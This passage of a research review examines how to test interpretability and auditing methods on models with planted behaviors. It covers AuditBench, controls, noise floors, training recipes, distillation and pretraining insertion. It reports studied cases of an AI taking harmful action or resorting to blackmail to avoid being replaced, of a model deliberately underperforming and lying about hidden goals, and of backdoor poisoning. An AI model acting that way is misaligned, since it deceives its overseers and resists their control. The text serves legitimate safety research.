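Public benchmarks are open to the same kind of guessing. AuditBench has 14 behaviors with four models each, and Sheshadri and colleagues allow ten guesses per audit. An auditor that had memorized the 14 behaviors could submit the same ten every time and succeed on 40 of the 56 models without examining any of them. Scoring the guesses from each audit against the behaviors of the other models would expose this.

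Finally, the investigator may not need the method. In AuditBench, the agent found the planted behavior in 35.5% of its runs just by chatting with the model, but the rate depended heavily on the behavior. When the behavior was strong concern for animal welfare, the agent found it in 60 of 64 runs, so a new tool that succeeded 90% of the time on those models would have been no improvement.

If a method uses a reference model, the investigator who can only chat should be able to question that model too. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the benefit of reading activations from the benefit of having a second model. The experiments in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* avoided this problem by sending every prompt from the chat-only agent to both models. Comparing two models' text can be a strong method on its own. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive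 for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method in which a language model describes the differences did about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders, and typically produced more abstract descriptions.

### Matching how strongly models show the behavior

If one planted model gives the false temperature twice as often as another, it may be easier to audit for that reason alone. Szablewski and colleagues therefore tried to equalize expression rates before comparing training recipes. For each model, they used the version trained with planted examples mixed into its regular preference training as the standard. They adjusted the learning rate and amount of data for the other versions until their rates matched the standard's on one set of prompts. They then measured the rates again on 435 new prompts, with one response to each.

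On the new prompts, all versions came within 6 percentage points of the standard except two OLMo cake models trained on documents. Those two gave false baking advice in 24.4% and 23.4% of responses, compared with 30.6% for the standard. Retraining the cake models with the data in a different order also widened the gaps. In one rerun, the standard reached 33.6% and another version 24.1%. Researchers should measure the rate for every trained model, because the same settings may not reproduce it.

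A gap of a few points also matters more when the behavior is rare. The original OLMo model favored Italian food in 3.0% of its responses to food prompts, and the versions trained to favor it did so in 9.2% to 14.5%. All are within 6 points of the standard, which is 11.5%. But training raised the rate by 6.2 points in the lowest version and by 11.5 points in the highest, almost twice as much.

A fair test needs to measure leakage separately, because two models can behave alike on baking questions while only one also brings up cakes on other topics. Szablewski and colleagues used 1,000 general prompts, excluding any about the planted subject. The planted behavior appeared in 0.14% of responses on average, and in at most 1.0% for any model in the main comparison. The judge also detected it in 0.02% of responses from the original models, so a small part of the measured leakage is probably error.

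General prompts are a fairly easy test. A model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients might recommend it for everyone, and questions about holidays or homework would not reveal this. Wang and colleagues use matched prompts without the trigger, which are a stricter test.

### Keeping the investigator uninformed

An investigator who knows what to look for can find it in very weak evidence. Szablewski and colleagues therefore used an uninformed investigator and a separate, informed grader for the activation oracle, as they did for steering. To avoid giving hints, they also used ten generic requests to describe the information in activations from prompts unrelated to the planted behavior. The original activation-oracle study used specific questions, but asking which oven temperature a model prefers, for example, would have revealed part of the answer.

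They used the same uninformed investigator to check whether ordinary responses revealed the planted behavior. It received unsteered responses to 20 prompts, such as a request for a story. For most models, its guesses were almost unrelated to the planted behavior. The exception was the group of submarine models, which the researchers excluded.

In the steering test, the investigator saw steered responses as well as ordinary ones, so it had twice as much text. To check whether the extra text explained its success, the researchers repeated part of the test with half as many responses of each kind, and the scores hardly changed.

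The grader needs only the planted content to judge a guess, so it would be sensible to hide whether the guess came from a model with that content or a control, and which tool the investigator used.

### Measuring false matches

A grader can also count wrong guesses as correct. To measure how often this happens, Szablewski and colleagues applied the grader for one behavior to guesses about models with a different behavior, such as the submarine grader to guesses about cake models. Any match must be a mistake or a coincidence, so the match rate gives a *noise floor* that a real result has to exceed.

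For the activation oracle at an early layer, the upper estimates of this rate were 3.6% for the submarine grader on cake models, 6.4% for the submarine grader on Italian-food models, and 2.7% for the Italian-food grader on submarine models. Almost all the matches came from one prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. There were no matches at a later layer. The researchers left out comparisons between the cake and Italian-food models because those tests shared prompts, so the results would have been less independent. Leaving them out probably makes the floor too low, because a vague guess about cooking could match either food behavior, while cakes and submarines are hard to confuse.

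On prompts unrelated to the planted behavior, sparse autoencoders scored above the noise floor for only one of 12 models. In that model, 6.2% of active features were relevant, compared with a floor of 5.7%. Without the floor, 6.2% might have looked like a modest success. The researchers left sparse autoencoders out of their main results, and they caution that each floor was imprecise because it rested on only seven scores.

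Models with other planted content can't replace the original model as a control. When Szablewski and colleagues ran the sparse autoencoder on prompts about food or war, without subtracting a reference model's activations, the original Gemma model also scored above the noise floor. The relevant features evidently came from the prompts or from Gemma's existing tendencies.

A score can also depend on chance during training. The reruns with reordered data test for this, and the cake models' scores changed little across these reruns compared with the differences between recipes. However, most methods did poorly on the cake models, and scores close to zero have little room to vary. The reruns would be more convincing with a behavior that the methods can usually find.

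### Choosing the reference model

Methods that subtract a reference model's activations can give different results depending on the reference. Szablewski and colleagues compared an ancestor with a sibling. Their ancestor for OLMo is the version of the model just before preference training. The sibling starts from the same version and goes through ordinary preference training, with nothing planted. If the effects of training simply added up, the two differences would be

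planted − ancestor = ordinary training + planted content

planted − sibling = planted content + differences between two runs of ordinary training

Subtracting the ancestor leaves the planted content mixed with everything the model learned in preference training. Subtracting the sibling removes most of this, but adds whatever the sibling learned differently. Results for activation oracles and steering were often similar with either reference, but logit-lens results differed widely. A logit-lens score is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers report which reference they used.

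For many planted models, an even more convenient reference is the model as it was just before researchers planted the content. Szablewski and colleagues could have used this reference for the models they planted content in after preference training, but not for those whose content they mixed into that training. They chose the earlier ancestor so that all the models in a family had the same reference.

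All of these references make an audit easier than it would be for most deployed models. If a company's model learned a false belief during training, nobody has a copy that went through the same training without learning it. The company may have earlier versions, but they differ in many other ways, and an outside auditor may not have access to them. Methods can work much less well without a reference. For one submarine model, relevant words received about 69% of the logit lens's probability on average when the researchers used activation differences, but about 0.001% when they used the planted model's activations alone. A researcher who wants to recommend a method for models without a reference should test it without one.

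### A worked example

Suppose researchers plant 20 false facts in 20 copies of a model, one in each. For each copy, they also train a control model on documents about the same topic that state the true fact. An investigator with an activation oracle examines all 40 models without knowing which are controls, and may answer that a model has no false belief. It also examines the 20 models with false facts using only chat. A grader then compares each report with the false fact planted in that model or, for a control, in its counterpart.

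| What the investigator reports | Planted models, with the oracle | Controls, with the oracle | Planted models, chat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right topic | 17 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| The exact false fact | 8 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Some false belief, right or wrong | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The oracle leads to the right topic in 85% of planted models, but also in 75% of controls. It is evidently good at revealing what the training documents were about, which can help an auditor decide what to ask, but it gives almost no indication of whether the documents were false.

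The exact fact is better evidence, with a rate of 40% for the planted models and 5% for the controls. But with only 20 models in each group, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 22% to 61% and 1% to 24%. If the three facts the investigator found by chatting were among the eight it found with the oracle, the oracle added five. That is encouraging, but if either approach was equally likely to be the only one that succeeded on each of those five models, the oracle would succeed on all five about 3% of the time.

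Szablewski and colleagues use one grader for the topic and a stricter one for the specific behavior, and for most oracle results they average the two verdicts. It is better to report both scores, because the average, which would be 62.5% here, hides that the method usually finds the topic but usually misses the fact.

The last row matters most to an auditor who doesn't know whether there is anything to find. The investigator reports a false belief in 90% of models with a planted one and in 60% of controls. If 1 in 100 models had such a belief, about 98% of the investigator's positive reports would be false alarms.

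When a method produces a numerical score, researchers can fix its false positive rate in advance and compare how many true cases it catches. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this for an activation oracle that classifies models' denials of their hidden goals. With the threshold set separately for each model to give 2% false positives, the oracle caught 18 of 282 lies (6%) by a model that deliberately underperforms in mathematics, and between 13% and 99% of the lies by seven other models. Setting these thresholds requires examples known to be honest, which an auditor of an unfamiliar model may not have.

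### What controls cannot establish

Controls can't match two models on everything except the planted content, because equalizing one property often changes another. To reach similar expression rates, Szablewski and colleagues trained one OLMo cake model on 960 examples and another on 13,504. If a method works better on one of them, the type or amount of training could be the cause. Wang and colleagues found that two cake models with the same expression rate differed in ordinary conversation. Even a control trained on true documents isn't a perfect match, because a writer has less reason to call the correct temperature, 350°F, surprising.

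A report that counts as a false alarm on a control may be correct, because the answer key doesn't cover the original model's own habits. Researchers can check each report by testing the model's behavior, but this is slow and not always conclusive.

The largest gap is the lack of a control model that learned the same content naturally. Researchers can compare a model that learned 450°F from synthetic documents with one that learned 350°F the same way, but they have no otherwise identical model that learned 450°F from ordinary pretraining text. A method could pass every comparison in this section and still depend on a property that only planted facts share.

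## How much the training recipe changes the result

To isolate the effect of the training recipe, Szablewski and colleagues compared models that showed the same planted behavior about equally often, and they kept their investigators uninformed. The recipe still mattered a great deal. For one behavior, one model's logit lens score was about 20 times as high as another's. But the recipe that makes a model easiest to interpret changes with the behavior, the interpretability method and the base model.

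### Sixty-one models with three behaviors

The study's three harmless behaviors are giving false baking advice, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. Every model has about one billion weights and starts from either OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data, or Google's Gemma 3.

Six of the seven recipes train a finished model on preference pairs, transcripts or documents, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh adds the planted examples to the model's regular preference training. The researchers trained one model for each combination of three behaviors, seven recipes and two base models, 42 in all. They trained another 14 by repeating the OLMo cake runs with the data in two new orders, and five more by repeating OLMo submarine runs with newly written data. They updated all the weights instead of training adapters.

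The researchers examined the models with activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, mostly using differences from a reference model. For the oracles, the differences came from 20 prompts unrelated to the behavior. For the other methods, they came from 10,000 ordinary chat exchanges, which the researchers didn't screen for food or military topics. They tried each method at two or three layers and reported the best result for each model. This makes every method look somewhat better than it would in a real audit, since an auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which layer is best.

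### Building a behavior into preference training

OLMo's post-training includes a DPO stage with 378,301 pairs of responses. To build a behavior into this stage, Szablewski and colleagues started from the version of OLMo just before it, changed or added a small share of the pairs, and reran the stage. This method, which they call "integrated DPO", is meant to approximate training as if the original data had happened to favor the behavior.

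They prepared the pairs differently for each behavior:

| Behavior | How they made the planted pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Italian food | Rewrote the chosen response in existing pairs to favor Italian food | About 1.2% |
| Submarines | Took pairs from another dataset, added submarines to the chosen response, and used the original chosen response as the rejected one | 1.8% |
| Cakes | Had a language model write new pairs whose responses differ only in one false fact | About 2.4% |

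They also considered swapping the chosen and rejected responses wherever the behavior appeared in the rejected one. They gave this up because it works only for behaviors already in the data. It could also reward answers originally labeled unhelpful or unsafe.

Planted pairs have much less effect when they are spread through a large dataset. The built-in submarine model was trained on 385,283 pairs, of which about 7,000 were submarine pairs. The OLMo model trained afterwards on submarine pairs alone reached a similar expression rate with only 368, though its learning rate was four times as high.

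The Gemma models are a weaker test of this idea. Szablewski and colleagues gave the finished Gemma model an extra DPO stage using OLMo's data, so they planted the pairs in a stage that Gemma's developers never ran.

### Large differences at similar expression rates

The logit lens shows the size of the differences most clearly. For each OLMo model, the table gives the average probability the lens assigned to relevant words when applied to activation differences at the best of three layers.

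| Recipe | Cakes | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into DPO | 0.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.1% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.1% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.1% | Left out |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Left out |

The submarine models mention submarines in 75% to 81% of their responses to military prompts, but their scores range from 3.4% to 68.7%. The built-in model mentions submarines most often but has the lowest score, so how often a model shows its behavior can't explain the order of the scores.

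Training on documents alone gave the highest score for cakes and the lowest for Italian food. Many of the small scores are no higher than the noise floor, so their exact order means little. Still, a researcher who tested only cake models would conclude that documents make planted content easiest to read, which the Italian-food results don't support.

The ranking of training recipes can reverse even between neighboring layers. In the last layer, the submarine model trained on transcripts alone scored 68.7% and the one trained on preference pairs alone scored 20.8%. One layer earlier, they scored 0.3% and 10.1%. The Jacobian lens gave similar results to the logit lens, but this is weak confirmation because the two lenses are identical at the last layer.

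With activation oracles and steering, the ranking of recipes also varied by behavior. The most consistent result was that the built-in model scored lowest or second-lowest for nearly every combination of behavior and base model. Its average oracle accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 41.1% for the trained models overall.

The built-in Italian-food model has the highest logit lens score of its group, 2.4%, which seems to be an exception. But that score comes from the middle layer, where the researchers report that no Italian-food model scored above the noise floor. At the two later layers, the model trained afterwards on mixed preference pairs scored higher.

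Changing the base model sometimes changed the ranking. The rankings for OLMo and Gemma were fairly similar on Italian food with oracles or steering, but they differed substantially on cakes. Training the cake models on the same data in a different order made little difference.

The effect of the recipe can also depend on whether the auditor uses a reference model. The oracle's accuracy varied widely between recipes when it read activation differences from the Italian-food models, but was roughly the same for all recipes when it read the planted models' own activations. An auditor without a reference model might therefore see no effect of the recipe in a group where an auditor with one sees a large effect.

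### Different data for the same behavior

The cake pairs were entirely synthetic, while the submarine and Italian-food pairs started from existing conversations. So when a recipe ranks differently for cakes and submarines, the cause could be the behavior, the source of the data, or both.

To test the effect of the data separately, Szablewski and colleagues made five more submarine models, using prompts and both responses that a language model wrote from scratch, as it had for cakes. The new models were generally harder to interpret than the originals, especially with the logit lens and steering. The gap varied enough between recipes to change their ranking.

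Some of the new models expressed their behavior at different rates from the originals. The model trained on mixed transcripts mentioned submarines in 67.8% of responses, compared with 76.6% for its original, so a weaker behavior might explain some of its lower scores. But the two models trained afterwards with DPO mentioned submarines slightly more often than their originals, so a weaker behavior can't explain why they were harder to interpret.

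The amount of training also changed. The original model trained on mixed preference pairs used 640 pairs, while the new one used 2,688 and a lower learning rate. Szablewski and colleagues haven't identified which property of the data matters, but their result shows that describing a planted model as "trained with DPO on submarine examples" isn't enough to predict how a method will do on it.

### Learning a behavior from another planted model

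The researchers also passed the behaviors on by distillation, in which one model (the student) trains on the responses of another (the teacher). For example, an OLMo model with a planted behavior answered prompts about cakes, and an unaltered Gemma model trained on its answers. OLMo students also trained on responses from Gemma teachers with planted behaviors. The researchers avoided pairing a teacher and student with the same base model, because traits can pass between such models through unrelated text, as a preference for cats did through lists of numbers.

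The teachers were the 42 main models and six unaltered models that followed a written instruction to show the behavior. The researchers trained two students from each teacher, one on answers about the relevant topic alone and one with general answers mixed in, for 96 students in total. They chose each student's stopping point so that its expression rate would be close to its teacher's or, for students of the instructed models, to the built-in model's. They left out nine students, eight because their teachers had been excluded and one because it wrote incoherent text.

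For students of trained teachers, average oracle accuracy was 16.3%, compared with 41.1% for trained models with the same base. The average was lower for all three behaviors on both base models, by between 5.3 and 55 percentage points. It also depended on how the teacher had learned:

| Teacher's training | Students' average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 5.6% |
| Documents | 21.7% |
| Transcripts | 28.9% |

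When researchers had applied DPO to the teacher afterwards, its students averaged 6.0%, compared with 10.8% for built-in models. The students also took much less computing to make. Training a finished model took about half an hour on one older A100 processor, while building a behavior into the DPO stage took about four hours on four H100s.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary planted models are easy to interpret partly because their training text has an unnatural style. A student is trained only on the teacher's answers, not on that text, and in those answers the behavior appears as part of the teacher's usual writing style.

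This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the students of instructed models well. Their teachers had no training on unnatural text, yet the oracle did particularly well on these students. Those results are hard to interpret because some of the students also showed the behavior in up to 3.2% of responses on unrelated topics, and an investigator could sometimes guess the behavior from their ordinary answers. They still show that distillation alone doesn't make a model hard to interpret.

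The students may also have had a weaker training signal, because the researchers didn't select answers that showed the behavior. The cake teachers gave false advice in only about 30% of their test responses, so their students probably saw many ordinary baking answers among the false ones. This would apply to students of instructed models too, so it can't explain why they differed from the other students. Training students only on answers that show the behavior would be a simple way to measure the effect of including the ordinary ones.

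### Why mixing in unrelated text gave different results

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, adding ordinary web text to the training data greatly weakened the traces of planted facts, even at one web document for every ten synthetic ones. Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent effect at a one-to-one ratio. In eight comparisons between mixed and unmixed OLMo models, oracle accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. Among students, mixing lowered average accuracy by 17.4 points when the teacher had learned from transcripts and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents.

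Part of the disagreement comes from the methods, since Minder and colleagues didn't test activation oracles. The results agree better for the logit lens, which both studies used. Mixed models tend to have lower logit lens scores when the scores are above the noise floor. Mixing reduced the submarine models' score from 68.7% to 16.2% with transcripts and from 20.8% to 9.5% with preference pairs.

But the choice of method doesn't explain everything. Wang and colleagues used the earlier study's Patchscope test on the OLMo cake models trained on documents, and found about as many relevant tokens with mixing as without. Both studies tested the same subject, the same kind of training data and the same kind of trace, so the remaining explanations are the base model and the details of training.

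The amount of text may be the most important of those details. Minder and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, whereas each OLMo cake model was trained on fewer than 1,000. Using fewer documents weakens the traces even without mixing in web text, so the small sets may have left weaker traces for the web text to remove.

Adjusting the training to match expression rates could also offset the effect of mixing. Among the OLMo cake models trained with DPO, the unmixed version was trained on 2,688 planted pairs, and the mixed version on about 6,750 planted pairs and as many unrelated ones. Minder and colleagues didn't equalize the strength of the planted fact, but that strength fell only slightly in two of their three models, so a weaker fact can't explain their whole result.

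Szablewski and colleagues discovered after their experiments that about 36% of the unrelated chat data consisted of duplicates. The reduced variety may have made mixing less effective for the models trained on transcripts and preference pairs. The duplicates don't explain the result for documents, because the researchers mixed those with web text.

Mixing weakens the traces left by a large set of documents about one topic, but it doesn't reliably make a planted model harder to interpret when expression rates are similar. Training the same base model on 1,000 and on 40,000 documents, with expression rates matched, would show whether the amount of text explains the difference. Until someone runs that experiment, researchers who use mixing need to measure its effect on their own models.

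### Why document-trained models were easier in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, while Szablewski and colleagues found no recipe whose models were consistently easiest to audit. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the AuditBench agent could question the models, and training on documents mainly affected what the models wrote.

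The difference was largest with a tool that makes a model continue many pieces of raw text outside the chat format. With this tool, the agent found 86.6% of the behaviors in document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% in those with KTO. The tool was much less helpful on models trained on transcripts. A model trained on documents describing its own behavior may continue a raw text with another such description, which would explain the difference.

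The tools that read or change activations made less difference. On document-trained models with the milder concealment training, they raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same concealment training, success was about 34% with or without them. With KTO, the tools lowered success by about 4 points for both kinds of model. Most of the advantage of document-trained models therefore came from their text, although the results with milder concealment are consistent with a small difference in their activations.

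Szablewski and colleagues also left the submarine models trained on documents out of their main results. These models were the study's clearest case of a behavior that showed in ordinary responses, and including them would have made the results look more like those of AuditBench.

AuditBench also used far more documents than Szablewski and colleagues, and its documents describe the model's behavior outright. Szablewski and colleagues conveyed the behavior indirectly, through texts such as news articles, advertisements and résumés.

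The evidence supports only the conclusion that training a model on documents describing its behavior makes that behavior easier to find by prompting. It is still unclear whether this training also makes the behavior easier to find in the activations of a 70-billion-parameter model, because AuditBench doesn't equalize how often the models show the behavior.

### Harder models are not necessarily more realistic

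Szablewski and colleagues call built-in training more realistic than planting a behavior afterwards, and models trained this way were usually harder to interpret. The study can't show that a planted model is more realistic if it is harder to interpret, because it didn't compare the planted models with models that had acquired the same behavior naturally.

The case that built-in training is realistic rests on the training procedure. A deployed model may acquire an unwanted habit from a few examples in a large and varied dataset, while its developers are teaching it many other things. Built-in training imitates this by mixing the planted pairs into other data, where they make up less than 2.5% of the total, with no separate stage that concentrates on them. This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on how easy the built-in models were to interpret.

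Low scores can have causes that also make a model less realistic. Wang and colleagues' results with the logit lens on raw activations suggest that damage from fine-tuning may be one. This damage probably doesn't explain the main results, which use activation differences, but a researcher who chose planted models only for their difficulty could end up with damaged ones.

The students raise a similar problem. They are often harder to interpret than the built-in models, but learning baking advice from another planted model isn't obviously closer to how a deployed model acquires a false belief. Szablewski and colleagues recommend the students as hard, inexpensive test cases, which is a more modest claim than saying they are realistic. A method that fails on them might still work on a natural behavior.

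In a post about an earlier version of the study, Szablewski and colleagues wrote that built-in training "does not fully solve the issue" and that they expected fully realistic methods to give significantly different results. They also suspected that their recipes produce differences in behavior that the expression rate doesn't capture. For example, two models might mention submarines equally often, but one might do so in a passing comparison and the other at length.

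Built-in training changes only one stage of post-training. The researchers expect content from earlier stages to be harder to find because later training would mix it more thoroughly with everything else, but they didn't test this. They also trained each group to a single expression rate, so they can't say how much easier a behavior is to find when a model shows it more often. Behaviors with higher rates tended to be easier to find, but they also differed in other ways.

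The results also do not show how these recipes would compare for deception or deliberate underperformance. A model can favor Italian food by making certain words more likely, but deceiving a user may require it to keep track of what the user knows. The researchers think models with one billion weights are probably too small for such sophisticated behavior.

Because OLMo's training data are public, researchers could test realism more directly. They could choose a habit that the original model learned in its DPO stage, such as ending answers with a question, remove the pairs that encourage it, and run the stage again. If the habit disappeared, the new model would serve as a reference that differs from the original mainly in lacking it. Researchers could then plant the habit in the new model with each recipe and compare interpretability methods' scores on the resulting models with their scores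 on the original. The most realistic recipe for that habit would be the one whose scores came closest to the original's.

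## Inserting the content during pretraining instead of afterwards

Ideally, the cake model would learn the 450°F baking temperature during pretraining, as other models learn 350°F. Researchers would change the temperature in every recipe, oven manual and forum post in a pretraining corpus, then train one model from scratch on the edited text and a second on the unedited text as a reference. This pair would provide a control that tests on planted models usually lack, a model that learned the content from ordinary pretraining text.

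Editing a fact this thoroughly is difficult. A cake baked at 450°F needs less time in the oven, so editors would also have to change baking times, explanations of why crusts brown, and advice on rescuing a burnt sponge. If they missed many of these passages, the model would be trained on a corpus that contradicts itself. Invented people and events are easier to insert because nothing in the corpus contradicts them.

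### Why spreading out the content might change how a model stores it

A bias toward baking in every context lowers the loss in narrow fine-tuning, but in pretraining it would worsen the model's predictions on almost every document. A model trained on the 450°F figure during pretraining would also learn it alongside what ovens and recipes are, so it would have no earlier temperature to override. These are arguments rather than measurements, but both suggest that the fact would be less conspicuous and more closely tied to the model's other knowledge.

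The difference in proportion is enormous. In a mixed fine-tune, the 20 million tokens that Slocum and colleagues used for each false fact make up half the documents. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, give 15 trillion tokens as the size of the pretraining data for Llama 3, the family that includes the 70-billion-weight model in those experiments. As a share of that corpus, the planted text would be

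20 million / 15 trillion ≈ 0.00013%

or one token in 750,000. If each training step covered four million tokens, the model would meet a 500-token planted document about once every 94 steps.

This calculation is for adding documents to a corpus. If researchers edited the existing text instead, the share would depend on how much of the corpus is about baking cakes.

### Fictional passages in OLMo

An early experiment inserted text at almost the same interval. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) took unfinished OLMo models with one and seven billion weights and continued pretraining them on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of a batch with passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage appeared ten times in identical form, ten times in different paraphrases,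 or once.

After each exposure, the model gave a higher probability to the right words in test sentences about the passage. The probability then fell until the next exposure, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated. Once the exposures stopped, the share of the gain that remained, R, shrank roughly with the logarithm of the number of further steps t:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

A model therefore loses about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. The constant a tended to be smaller for paraphrases than for identical copies. Copies produced larger gains at first, but after 2,000 steps the remaining gains were similar for both methods.

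Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact only if it sees the fact again before losing what it gained the last time. If they are right, a model would never learn a very rare fact, however long pretraining lasted. They also found that reducing the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made models forget faster. So the number of planted documents doesn't by itself determine whether a model will retain a fact.

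The stage of pretraining made little difference to how much a model gained from an exposure to a passage. OLMo gained about as much after 1.5 trillion tokens as after 170 billion. The researchers tracked the probabilities of output words and did not examine activations, so the experiment shows how quickly the models learned and forgot the passages but not how they stored them.

### Models pretrained in pairs

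Wei and colleagues trained complete models in pairs, a standard one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with additions. The main set has eight models, covering two sizes (one and eight billion weights) and two corpora (100 and 500 billion tokens). The additions include book passages, test questions and biographies of invented people. They total 79.9 million tokens, which is 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. The researchers found no loss of general ability in the models with added text.

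The researchers placed each addition between two ordinary documents and decided at random whether it would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also removed 7,540 web documents that matched an addition, so that the counts would be accurate. The texts that appear zero times serve as controls, because a method that attributes knowledge of one of those biographies to the model has produced a false positive.

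With the same number of copies, models trained on a larger corpus memorized less of the inserted text. In six other models with one billion weights, the researchers inserted the text during only part of pretraining. A model trained on it only in the first quarter had forgotten it by the end, while a model trained on it only in the last quarter remembered more than one trained on it throughout.

The researchers also tested whether they could use statistics computed from a model's output probabilities to tell which texts it had seen. For the biographies in the eight-billion-weight model with the larger corpus, the best AUROC was 0.57 after one copy, 0.69 after four, 0.90 after 16 and 1.00 after 64. This task is easier than an audit, because the tester already has the text and only has to decide whether the model saw it. The low score after one copy is only weak evidence that pretraining hides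 content well, since the model may have learned very little from a single copy.

Wei and colleagues prepared for tests of interpretability methods on these models but did not report any. They used separate matrices for reading in tokens and for producing output scores, which suits the logit lens. They also suggest using the biographies to study whether knowledge is stored in particular weights.

A biography repeated word for word 256 times is unlike most natural facts, which appear in many wordings, so the models trained on paraphrased biographies are probably better test cases. At high repetition, the larger of these models was better than the model trained on exact copies at supplying personal details from a name alone.

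### How the dose depends on model size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors instead of facts. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights and found that the number of planted documents needed to create a backdoor was nearly the same at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. They measured all of these effects through the models' outputs.

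This seems to conflict with Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus weakened a model's memory of the same text. The results may differ partly because of what was measured. A backdoor can keep working while the association behind it weakens, whereas tests of memory detect smaller changes. Later training may also interfere less with a backdoor because its unusual trigger shares little with ordinary text. Kaplan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where facts about places named with random codes barely disturbed facts about real places. Researchers would have to measure the dose needed for an ordinary fact, such as a baking temperature.

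### Changing what a corpus says about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to editing a corpus in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether the many descriptions of dangerous AI on the web make language models behave worse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI.

For one model, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove 9.3% of the documents in the main pretraining corpus, and replaced them by reusing documents that had passed the filter. For two others, they kept the whole corpus and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and act either well or badly. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it chose the misaligned one. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not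 those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good behavior in the added examples generalized to scenarios that no document covered, but the bad behavior did not. Removing text had a clear effect but required replacing nearly a tenth of the corpus. Editing out a broad attitude would require changes on a similar scale, while changing a single fact, such as a baking temperature, would affect far less text.

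The study shows that changing pretraining data can alter a model's behavior in a controlled way. It doesn't show how the models store the change, because Tice and colleagues tested the models' choices and personality traits but not their activations. The inserted content was also a large share of the data, at one percent of the tokens. That is about 7,500 times the share that 20 million tokens would have in the Llama 3 corpus.

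### Training on documents between pretraining and post-training

Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only during midtraining, the last 10% of training before post-training. This suggests that researchers can avoid repeating pretraining. They can take a pretrained model, train it on synthetic documents, and then turn it into an assistant, so that the planted content goes through post-training as natural knowledge does.

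Li and colleagues used this order in *Model Spec Midtraining*. In one experiment, they trained two copies of a Llama model with eight billion weights on different documents explaining the same taste in cheese. One set attributed it to a preference for affordable things and the other to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterward, the copy trained on the affordability documents favored affordable options in art and transportation, and the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

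These two models would make a good test for interpretability methods. Both learned the same cheese preferences from the same conversations, but for different reasons, and the researchers know which reason each set of documents gave. An investigator who looked only at answers about cheese couldn't tell the models apart. Li and colleagues judged the models by their answers and actions, so this test remains to be done.

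The documents and the later conversations also worked better together than separately. In another experiment, a model acting as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can take a harmful action to prevent this. Training one Qwen model on 41 million tokens of documents and then fine-tuning it on conversations reduced its rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5%. Neither kind of training alone came close to this. Researchers who measure the effect of planted content before post-training may therefore underestimate it.

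Developers now train their own products on such documents. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (the company's account of how the model should think and behave) and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In one experiment, training on a large set of these texts reduced how often a model resorted to blackmail in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the post's techniques on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

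Like Slocum and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues found documents more effective than conversations for teaching a model information. They say they don't fully understand the effect, but they suggest that a model learns facts mainly from documents during pretraining and learns from conversations how to use those facts. They think a model that sees new information only in the assistant's replies may learn that the assistant makes things up.

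At least one developer trains its models on thousands of synthetic documents about one subject, which weakens the objection that no real model learns this way. The amounts can be similar to those in research on false facts. One set of about 12,000 stories had 30 million tokens. If such training leaves readable traces, a method that detects them could be useful on deployed models.

But the similarity is limited to some kinds of content. Anthropic's documents describe the model's own character and values, so they resemble AuditBench's documents about PRISM-4 more than a set of documents about cakes. A deployed model that believed something false about baking would more likely have learned it from scattered web pages. The order of training also differs. Most researchers plant false facts in a finished assistant, whereas in Anthropic's experiments the model was trained on the documents before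 the conversations.

Even when documents come from a developer, the assistant may not fully adopt their content as its own view. After this training, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. An interpretability method could correctly find what a model has learned about Claude without showing that the model applies it to itself.

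### What early insertion costs

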